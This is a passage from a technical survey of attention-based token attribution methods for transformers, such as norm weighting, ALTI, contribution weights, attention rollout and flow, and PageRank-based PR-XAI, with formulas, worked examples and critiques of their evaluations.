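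The early evidence for norm weighting came from running BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Raw attention was high for separators, commas, full stops and the classification token that BERT adds at the start, but their weighted vectors were generally short. The rank correlation between attention and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely offset each other, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between vector length and frequency rank, whereas attention had almost no correlation with frequency (0.06).

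Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German–English translation model from five random starting points and used each weighting to match German words with their English translations. When they matched German words with the English word the model was about to produce, norm weighting lowered the error rate against human word alignments from 47.7 to 41.4 percent in the best layer. When they used the English word the model had just read, norm weighting lowered the rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

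Norm weighting was thus clearly better at finding corresponding words, but this test measures agreement with people, not faithfulness. The test also shows a limit of any single-layer weight. In one example, the model had just received "a" and was about to produce "student". Its early layers drew mainly on the German "ein", and its later layers on "Schüler". An explanation of "student" based on an early layer would have highlighted the article instead of the noun.

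### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but passes on little content. Sinks arise partly because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT uses separators this way, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found support that interpretation.

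Translation models use the end-of-sentence token of the source text for the same purpose. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) report that this token's value vectors have almost zero length. In nearly every layer, attention to the token rose with the contribution of the residual connection, which carries information from the translation written so far. High attention to the token thus indicated that the model was skipping the source text.

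In current decoder-only models, the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave the first token an average of 71 percent of its attention on educational web text. A ranking by raw attention would therefore often place that token first regardless of the prompt's content.

### The residual connection and layer normalisation

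Norm weighting covers only what attention brings in. The residual connection then adds the old vector $x_i$, and BERT normalises the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, include both steps. Let $y$ be the sum of all the parts, including $x_i$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$ and rescales each entry by a learned factor $\gamma$. Apart from a constant, one can apply it to each part $u$ separately:

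$$g(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma,$$

where $m(u)$ is the mean of the entries of $u$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The normalised parts add up exactly to the normalised whole, because every part has the same divisor. The method treats that divisor as given, however, although every token helps to determine it. The weight of token $j$ is the length of its normalised part, and for $j = i$ this part includes the old vector.

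In the example of the comma, noun and verb, suppose the verb's own position receives the update. Its old vector has length 5 and points the same way as its value vector. Ignoring the layer's normalisation step, the verb's contribution grows from 0.10 to 5.10, and its normalised weight rises from 0.13 to 0.89. The noun's weight drops to 0.10 and the comma's to 0.01.

Real models show a similar shift. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated what share of a position's new vector comes from other tokens, averaged over the Wikipedia texts:

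| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total reserved for the residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention, lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, usually assigns half the total to the residual. In these models, this assumption overstates the exchange between tokens by a factor of more than two. The right proportion also depends on the model, since other tokens supplied 37 percent of the total in the smallest BERT and 15 percent in the large one.

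Including more of the layer does not always improve the result. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the calculation to the residual connection and normalisation that follow the feed-forward block, but left out the block's own output. It combined the weights across the layers of a BERT model that classified movie reviews and compared the resulting token ranking with gradients multiplied by the input. The correlation was −0.11 for raw attention, 0.44 for norm weighting and 0.73 with the actual residual. Adding the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. The same drop and recovery occurred on two other datasets.

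The cause appears to be a few extreme scaling factors. The second normalisation tends to have an unusually small factor where the first has an unusually large one, so including only one of them gives those entries far too much weight. A definition that covers more of the layer can therefore be worse than a simpler one if it includes only one of two components that offset each other.

### Distance from the layer's output

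A vector's length does not reflect its direction. Suppose that, after multiplication by the attention weights, "storm" contributes the vector $(4, 0)$, "calm" contributes $(-3, 0)$ and "boat" contributes $(0, 2)$. Their sum is $(1, 2)$. "Storm" has the longest vector, but "calm" cancels most of it, so the sum is closer to the vector for "boat" than to either of the others.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore measure how close each contribution is to the output. Their method, ALTI, starts from the same decomposition of attention, residual connection and normalisation. If $T_i(x_j)$ is the part from token $j$ and $y_i$ the output, the weight is

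$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\right)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. In the example the output has a length of 3 by this measure. "Storm" lies at a distance of 5, "calm" at 6 and "boat" at 1, so the numerators are 0, 0 and 2, and "boat" gets the entire weight. Summing absolute values instead of squares also limits the influence of a few entries that are disproportionately large in these models.

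To isolate the effect of using distances, Ferrando and colleagues compared norm weighting with a version of ALTI that uses Euclidean distance, combining the layers in the same way for both. On movie reviews with BERT, comprehensiveness (higher is better) was 0.300 for distances and 0.134 for norms, and sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.045 for distances and 0.180 for norms. Distances also scored better on the other three datasets and with two other encoder models. Switching from Euclidean distance to absolute values made a smaller difference, raising comprehensiveness from 0.300 to 0.317.

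GlobEnc's ranking had correlated well with gradients, but on the same movie reviews its comprehensiveness was 0.174, lower than that of all five gradient-based methods in the comparison. When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalisation to ALTI, almost nothing changed. The normalisation's large effect in GlobEnc therefore seems to come from combining it with vector lengths, and is little evidence of whether a transition weight needs it in general.

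In the translation setting, Ferrando and colleagues compared four weights in the same layer. The word alignment error was 47.7 percent for attention, 41.4 for norm weighting, 42.5 for norms with the residual connection and normalisation, and 38.8 for ALTI. The two middle figures differ by less than the variation between training runs, so adding the residual connection and normalisation made no clear difference here.

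### The feed-forward block

The feed-forward block cannot move information between tokens, but it can change their relative weights because the vector it receives already mixes information from several tokens. For example, a unit might output its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If token A contributes 2 to the input and token B contributes −3, the sum is −1, the unit outputs zero, and both contributions vanish. If B contributes −1 instead, the sum is 1 and both contributions pass through unchanged. The effect of A's contribution therefore depends on B's, so there is no simple way to split the output between them.

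*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced *Value Zeroing*, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how the output of the whole layer changes. This measurement includes the effect of the feed-forward block without needing a formula to split it. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applies the method to speech models and attributes its reliability mainly to this wider coverage.

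Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, split the unit's output with Integrated Gradients instead, which yields shares that add up exactly to that output. They measured how much the feed-forward block changed the ranking of weights as one minus the rank correlation between the weights before and after it. The average change per layer was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The block tended to strengthen links between fragments of one word and between the words of a fixed expression.

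The residual connection and the next normalisation then undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the block through the residual connection was more than twice as long as the block's output, and the normalisation shrank the entries the block affected most. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 percent of entries with the smallest scaling factors, the change due to the block fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. Leaving out the feed-forward block, as GlobEnc and ALTI do, may therefore matter less than the block's size suggests, at least in small models like these.

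### Agreement with the direction of the output

ALTI gave "storm" and "calm" the same weight, zero, although one pushes the output to where it ended up and the other pushes against it. Contribution Weights, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keep the sign. If $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed value vector and $o_i$ the sum of everything that attention brings to position $i$, the weight is

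$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector, and its agreement in direction with the output. With several heads, $o_i$ is the sum over all of them, so a head that contributes little to the layer gets little weight. The weights over all tokens and heads add up to one, and a token that opposes the output gets a negative weight. For the invented example the three definitions give three different pictures:

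| Token | Vector | Normalised length | ALTI | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| storm | (4, 0) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.8 |
| calm | (−3, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | −0.6 |
| boat | (0, 2) | 0.22 | 1 | 0.8 |

The norm weights in the first column measure the leave-one-out effect within a single attention step. If "storm" were removed and everything else stayed fixed, the output would move by 4, the length of the token's vector. A contribution weight measures how much of the actual output lies in the token's direction. The two measures differ when token vectors partly cancel, and only an experiment can show which is more useful for predicting what the model does.

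Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran such an experiment on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared raw attention, norm weighting, norm weighting divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. For each head and layer, they averaged a token's weight over all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate, whether the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens were removed. Raw attention did worst. Adding direction to the measure improved the results more than adding length did. The order was similar on web text, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering tasks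 for longer when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove.

This is the best evidence so far on current decoder-only models, but it depends on the decision never to remove sinks in the main experiment. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded them because they regard sinks as tokens without meaning. When they did allow sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights led to a gradual decline. They interpret the collapse as a failure of attention weights, which wrongly rank sinks as important. Yet a larger rise in perplexity after removing top-ranked tokens normally counts in a weighting's favour, and by that rule attention weights did better. Excluding sinks is reasonable for finding the words whose content matters, but harder to justify for finding everything the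 output depends on.

Sinks seem to have a function. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71 percent of the attention but has an average contribution weight of only 0.14. The paper lists identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The first token's value vector is short and points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector in the layers with a sink, perplexity rose steadily.

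They conclude that the sink cancels the small contributions of many irrelevant tokens, which would otherwise add up. Suppose the other tokens' average vector has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.3, with a cosine of −0.2. If the sink gets all the attention, the head's output has length 0.30, but if it gets 88 percent, the two vectors partly cancel and the length falls to 0.27. A first token like this carries little meaning and ranks low by contribution weight, but the model still needs it, so it isn't ancillary if that means it can be removed safely.

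For all other tokens, attention remains the most informative single factor. In Llama-3.1-8B it accounts for 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights, rising to 58 percent when multiplied by relative length and 83 percent when multiplied by the cosine. For the first token, attention alone accounts for only 8 percent. These figures describe what contribution weights consist of and are not separate evidence that the weights are faithful. They suggest that raw attention can look reasonable in one study and poor in another depending on how many sinks the texts contain and whether the test counts them.

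### Large contributions that do not affect the target

All of these weights describe a layer's output, not the prediction. Suppose the target's score depends only on the first entry of the output vector in the example. "Storm" then raises the score by 4, "calm" lowers it by 3 and "boat" has no effect, although "boat" gets all the weight under ALTI and ties for the highest contribution weight. If the score depends only on the second entry, only "boat" affects it, although "boat" has the shortest vector. The weights are the same in both cases because their definitions don't refer to the target.

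Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the network, so it cannot explain why a model chose one label over another. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) makes the same criticism of almost all methods in this family. The later methods ALTI-Logit and DecompX include the output in the calculation.

The removal experiment on contribution weights doesn't fill this gap either. It averages each token's weight over all later positions and measures perplexity over the whole text, so it shows which value vectors matter in general but not which tokens led to a particular word. It can also remove a token in one head and keep it in another, so it tests the weights within layers rather than a ranking of the input tokens.

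Researchers still use vector lengths, but some now check them against an intervention. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures an attention head's contribution by the average length of its output vectors, then sets the head's output to zero to find its causal effect.

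## Carrying the weights through all the layers

To score the input tokens, a method has to trace influence from the target's position down through every layer. It can multiply the weights along each route, treat them as limits on how much influence can flow, or follow a random walk from token to token. This choice can change the ranking of tokens as much as the weights do.

### Attention rollout

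Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which treats each weight as a share. They average a layer's attention matrix over its heads to get $A^{(\ell)}$. To represent the residual connection, they add the identity matrix $I$, which links each position to itself, and halve the sum so that each row adds up to one:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(\ell)}.$$

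Half of each position's new vector thus counts as its old content and half as content that attention brought in. Rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer to the bottom one:

$$P = R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}.$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$ in the last layer that rollout traces back to input token $j$. The matrix product multiplies the shares along each route from $i$ to $j$ and adds up the results. In a decoder-only model, the row for the last position contains the input tokens' attribution scores for the next-token prediction.

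Suppose a decoder has three tokens and an attention matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The zeros reflect the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. With the residual included, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.3, 0.15, 0.55). If a second layer has the same weights, the last token's row becomes

$$0.3\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.15\,(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.55\,(0.3, 0.15, 0.55) = (0.5025,\ 0.195,\ 0.3025).$$

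After one layer the last token ranks first with 0.55. After two layers the first token does, although the attention weights are the same.

Rollout ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the actual strength of the residual connection. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's result as a description of how attention propagates, not of how the network's vectors evolve. Other weights can be multiplied through the layers in the same way, such as GlobEnc's norm-based weights and ALTI's distance-based weights.

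### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that link can carry. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from the target's position at the top to that token at the bottom, given that everything that enters a position in between must leave it again. A single route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights of all the links along the route.

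In the example with two layers, the first token can receive 0.30 through its own position, 0.15 through the second and 0.30 through the third, for a total of 0.75. The second token can receive 0.30 and the last one 0.55. Each total is a separate maximum flow, so the three don't add up to one. With twelve identical layers, the flows are 1, 0.70 and 0.55. The last token's flow stays at 0.55 because its only route is straight down, and every link on that route has a capacity of 0.55. Rollout would raise 0.55 to the twelfth power, which is less than 0.001.

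Attention flow is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give flow's running time as proportional to the square of the number of layers times the fourth power of the number of tokens, and rollout's as proportional to the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the running time by sixteen for flow and by four for rollout.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token with a marker for an unknown word and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so combining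 the layers improved little on the best single layer. On movie reviews with DistilBERT, they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlations were low, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout has done less well in larger tests. Azarkhalili and colleagues ran it on BERT classifiers for five datasets, masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring AOPC, the average drop in the predicted label's probability. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five. GlobEnc, which also multiplies matrices but uses vector lengths and the actual residual, beat rollout on four of the five, for example by 0.373 to 0.322 on SST2. When they masked the bottom-ranked tokens, GlobEnc beat rollout on all five. Much of rollout's weakness therefore seems to come from the weights it multiplies.

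### Drift towards the first token

Abnar and Zuidema used an encoder without a causal mask and warned that in a decoder both of their methods would favour the initial tokens. They recommended first correcting for how much of the text each position can attend to. In the example, this bias arises because the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) in every layer. It keeps all the weight it receives, while every later token passes some of its weight to earlier ones, so after enough layers the first token has almost all the weight.

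The speed of this drift depends on how much of each layer's output rollout assigns to attention. The table uses the attention matrix from the example throughout and changes only the number of layers and that share:

| Share for attention | Layers | First token | Second token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.976 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
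| 0.2 | 12 | 0.765 | 0.143 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.303 | 0.122 | 0.575 |

When the residual and attention have equal shares, the first token holds about 97.6 percent after twelve layers, followed by the second token and then the last. When attention's share is 0.05, the last token ranks first again and the second token ranks last. Changing only the assumed residual share can change which token ranks first.

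Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift is unavoidable in a model made only of attention layers, without residual connections. If the matrices that produce queries and keys stay bounded, along with the accumulated value transformations, the weight on any token $j$ after the first satisfies

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t,$$

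where $t$ counts the layers and $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The limit falls exponentially with depth, and faster for later tokens. The proof relies on the fact that the softmax formula for attention weights never gives a permitted link a weight of exactly zero. Every position therefore has some route to the first token, and no route leads away from it. Restricting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens slows the drift without stopping it. If all tokens can attend to an opening block of several tokens, the weight collects on that whole block.

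Some models counteract the drift by penalising distance. In one such scheme, called ALiBi, each token of distance lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $m$. Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the total weight on a token $d$ positions back is then proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+d}{d}\, e^{-md}.$$

The exponential term penalizes distance, while the binomial term grows with distance because a larger distance can be split across the layers in more ways. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m - 1)$, so with $m = 1$ the peak is about 7 tokens back for $t = 12$ and 14 tokens back for $t = 24$. A deeper network therefore draws on earlier tokens, even if every layer weights nearby tokens much more heavily.

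Attention sinks make the drift worse. As the previous section reported, Llama-3.1-8B gives the first token 71 percent of its attention on average. If every later position did this in all 32 layers, rollout that weights attention and the residual equally would leave less than a millionth of the weight for all other tokens combined.

The drift toward early tokens partly reflects how these models behave. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task in which the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. They tested the networks on sequences where two positions held identical items and only the correct position varied. The networks were more accurate when the correct item came earlier, and adding layers strengthened this preference. Rollout should therefore give early tokens some advantage, but it may give them far too much.

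Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how much. They replaced the fixed half with a share for attention, $\lambda_t$, that they estimate separately for each layer:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\text{Attn}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}.$$

Here $X^{(t-1)}$ and $X^{(t)}$ are the vectors before and after the attention step, and Attn is what attention adds. If the old vectors have size 10 and attention adds 2 in the same direction, the share is $(12 + 2 - 10)/24$, or one sixth. If attention adds 2 in the opposite direction, it only shrinks the old vectors, and its share is zero.

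They compared the resulting profile of weights by position with one from gradients, for ten decoder-only models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured the difference as the average distance weight would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance averaged 0.62 for rollout without a residual, barely less (0.60) with the fixed half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end of the text than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a similar shape for untrained networks, because the causal mask gives early tokens more influence and the residual connection preserves the influence of the last token.

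Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved when all the weight ends up on the first token. Under conditions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, this depends on the sum of the shares $\lambda_t$ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, all the weight eventually moves to the first token, which happens with any fixed share, however small. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some of their weight at any depth. In the table above, the sums for the three twelve-layer rows are 6, 2.4 and 0.6.

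These results correct the average effect of position, but they don't show that the corrected rollout finds the right tokens in a particular prompt. The profiles are averages over 1,000 texts, and for the ALiBi models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention weights. A rollout can match the average profile almost perfectly without using any information about the words. A high rollout score in a decoder is therefore informative only if it is higher than usual for that position.

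Rollout performed poorly in the one direct test of it as an explanation for a generative decoder. *AtMan* (2023) appended the target to the prompt and collected the attention from the target's positions. On SQuAD question answering, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention scores and observes the effect. On images, rollout's scores concentrated on the last two image patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the causal mask. Collecting attention from several final positions may therefore produce a different distortion from the drift towards the first token. That drift also matters for HETA, which uses a form of rollout to weight its other signals.

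### Adding the gradient

Rollout produces the same scores whichever output one wants to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object to this, and also to the way rollout adds up contributions that should cancel because some support the output and others oppose it. Their method keeps the matrix product but replaces the attention matrix in each layer:

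$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \text{mean over heads of } \bigl(\nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)}\bigr)^{+}.$$

Here $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each attention weight, $R$ is a relevance score they pass back from the output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative entries to zero. *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) notes that Chefer and colleagues later simplified the method by replacing $R$ with the attention weights.

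Suppose a classifier reads "fantastic food, terrible service" and gives both adjectives an attention weight of 0.4. For the label "positive", the gradient is 2 for "fantastic" and −1.5 for "terrible", so the simplified weights are 0.8 and 0. For the label "negative", the gradients have the opposite signs, so the weights are 0 and 0.6. Plain rollout would give both adjectives the same score, whichever label is chosen.

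The identity matrix plays a different role here, because the rows no longer have to add up to one. Writing $E_\ell$ for the second term, two layers give

$$(I + E_2)(I + E_1) = I + E_1 + E_2 + E_2 E_1.$$

When the gradients are small, as they are for a very confident prediction, the last term almost vanishes. The score is then close to the sum of the direct links in each layer, and routes through intermediate tokens contribute little to it. The effective strength of the residual therefore depends on the size of the gradients, not on the residual itself.

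In the tests by Azarkhalili and colleagues, the gradient-weighted version with relevance scores beat rollout on all five datasets, although the gain varied. On SST2, masking the top tokens gave an AOPC of 0.399, against 0.322 for rollout. On IMDb, which has longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.355 and 0.354. The gap on IMDb was clearer when masking the bottom tokens, where a lower AOPC is better. The gradient-weighted version scored 0.045, against 0.123 for rollout. On this dataset, the gradient mainly helped to keep important tokens out of the bottom of the ranking.

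### PageRank on a layered graph

These comparisons change several things at once. PR-XAI, the method that Azarkhalili and colleagues propose, allows a cleaner comparison because its three versions differ only in their weights. It uses PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank models a person who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page, and it scores each page by how often that person visits it.

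PR-XAI builds a graph with one node for every token at every level of the network. A text of $t$ tokens in a model with $l$ layers has $t(l+1)$ nodes. For "It is cute." in DistilBERT, there are six tokens, including two special markers, and six layers, which makes 42 nodes. Edges connect each level to the next, and the random walk can follow them both up and down. The scores $x$ solve

$$x = \alpha P x + (1-\alpha)\,v,$$

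where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between nodes, $v$ gives every node an equal chance of being the destination of a jump, and $\alpha = 0.85$. At each step, the walk follows an edge with probability 0.85 and jumps with probability 0.15. A computer finds the solution by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each repetition shrinks the error to at most 0.85 of its previous size.

The three versions define the edge weights as follows, averaging over the heads in each case:

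1. PR-A uses the attention weight.
2. PR-G uses the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight, with negative values set to zero.
3. PR-AG multiplies the attention weight by its gradient and again sets negative values to zero.

An invented example with three links shows how these definitions can disagree:

| Token | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
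| not | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| slow | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

Attention ranks "and" first, the gradient ranks "slow" first and the product ranks "not" first. The product has the best justification because it approximates how much the output would change if the attention weight became zero. The gradient alone leaves out the size of that weight.

Azarkhalili and colleagues show a similar difference when BERT classifies the sentence "it is not too fast and not too slow". Attention alone gave almost uniform scores. The gradient favoured the first "not" and gave more weight to "fast" than to "slow". Their product emphasised both occurrences of "not" and both adjectives. This matches what a reader would expect, so it is evidence that the attribution is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

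### What changes when only the weights change

The masking tests are better evidence. This table gives the AOPC for each edge weight, with the same propagation in every row:

| Edge weight | SST2, top masked (higher is better) | IMDb, top masked (higher is better) | SST2, bottom masked (lower is better) | IMDb, bottom masked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.191 | 0.061 |
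| Positive gradient | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.154 | 0.041 |
| Product | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.122 | 0.012 |

The product was best in all four columns. It also beat the other two weights on the remaining three datasets, and on SST2 and Yelp with DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The gradient alone was slightly worse than attention at finding the most important tokens in these two datasets, but better at finding the unimportant ones. This makes sense if many links with high attention have little effect on the label. A near-zero gradient can identify such links, but a large gradient on a link with almost no attention can push an unimportant token to the top of the ranking.

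The choice of weights matters less for the top of the ranking than the paper's emphasis on the combined version suggests. On IMDb, the product raised AOPC by only 0.019 over attention. AttCAT, an existing method that combines gradients, features and attention weights without a random walk, reached 0.405 on SST2 and 0.371 on IMDb, both within 0.01 of PR-AG. Most of the benefit may therefore come from combining attention with gradients rather than from PageRank.

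On Yelp, a dataset of reviews of restaurants and other businesses, PartialLRP, which passes relevance backwards from the output, scored slightly better than PR-AG for the top tokens, with an AOPC of 0.443 against 0.437. AttCAT was best for the bottom tokens, with 0.103 against PR-AG's 0.107. PR-AG had no statistically significant advantage on this dataset, unlike on the other four. Azarkhalili and colleagues suggest that this is because Yelp reviews contain more mixed verdicts, strong qualifiers and specialised words such as "overpriced", but they did not test these explanations.

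Another experiment added irrelevant text to 5,000 IMDb reviews. Azarkhalili and colleagues took sentences from a web corpus, kept those that a classifier labelled neutral and that had little similarity to the review, and placed them before and after it. They then measured how many of the top-ranked tokens from the original review stayed at the top:

| Method | Top 10%, 50–100 tokens added | Top 10%, 100–200 tokens added | Top 25%, 50–100 tokens added | Top 25%, 100–200 tokens added |
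|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AG | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| AttCAT | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| KernelShap | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Raw attention | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

KernelShap estimates each token's effect from many partly masked copies of the text. PR-AG was the most stable method throughout, but its lead over AttCAT was only 0.03 with the longer additions. A fixed list of sentiment words would also pass this robustness test perfectly. The experiment left out PR-A and PR-G, so it can't show whether PR-AG's stability comes from the weights or from PageRank.

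### Problems in the construction of PR-XAI

The paper defines $P$ as a matrix whose columns sum to one, with $P_{ij}$ as the probability of moving from node $j$ to node $i$. The printed algorithm, however, normalises along the last axis, which makes the rows sum to one. Taken literally, the printed formulas would give every node the same score, because a matrix whose rows sum to one leaves a uniform vector unchanged and the jumps are uniform too. The published scores vary, so the software must treat the rows as starting points. NetworkX, the graph library that Azarkhalili and colleagues used, does so by default. The discrepancy is therefore probably only in the notation, but it matters to anyone who programs the method from the paper.

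The printed algorithm also gives each edge the same weight in both directions before it normalises the matrix. On a connected graph of this kind, a random walk without jumps visits each node in proportion to the total weight of the edges that touch it, so longer routes make no difference to the scores. The jumps weaken this relationship, but a token's direct links may still account for much of its score. Azarkhalili and colleagues credit PR-AG's results on long texts to indirect connections between tokens. Testing this would require comparing PR-AG with a simple sum of the same edge weights.

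The walk doesn't follow the network's computation very closely either. BERT has twelve layers, and even if every step led downwards, a walk from the top would reach the input without a jump only about 14 percent of the time ($0.85^{12}$). The graph has no edges for the residual connection, and the jumps are the same whatever the target. In PR-A, nothing depends on the output being explained.

### The same weights with maximum flow

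In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) had already tried the same three weights as capacities in attention flow. They connect all the nodes at the top to one source and all the input tokens to one destination, then look for a single largest flow through the network.

This problem often has more than one solution. Suppose the upper layers can pass 0.6 in total, and each of two input tokens could receive all of it. Giving everything to the first token, everything to the second, or half to each are equally good solutions with different scores. To choose one, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that grows as the flow on any edge approaches zero or its capacity. If $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ the flow on edge $e$ and $u_e$ its capacity, they minimise

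$$-F - \mu \sum_e \bigl[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\bigr].$$

This problem has a unique solution for any positive $\mu$, and a small $\mu$ keeps the solution close to a maximum flow. If the two tokens in the example have identical connections, each now receives half.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when added to every possible set of other features. But they define the value of a set of tokens as the sum of the flows those tokens already have, so each token adds exactly its own flow to any set, and its Shapley value equals that flow by definition. The result is correct, but it doesn't show how the model would respond if a token were removed.

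The baseline methods have identical results in this paper and in the PR-XAI paper, so the two sets of experiments appear to be directly comparable:

| Capacity | SST2, top masked (higher is better) | IMDb, top masked (higher is better) | SST2, bottom masked (lower is better) | IMDb, bottom masked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.199 | 0.061 |
| Positive gradient | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.034 |
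| Product | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.084 | 0.014 |

Under maximum flow, the product is again the best weight for the top tokens, and the choice of weight matters much more than under PageRank. On IMDb, replacing attention with the gradient raised AOPC by 0.178 under maximum flow but lowered it by 0.006 under PageRank. The better weights under one propagation method may therefore not be better under another.

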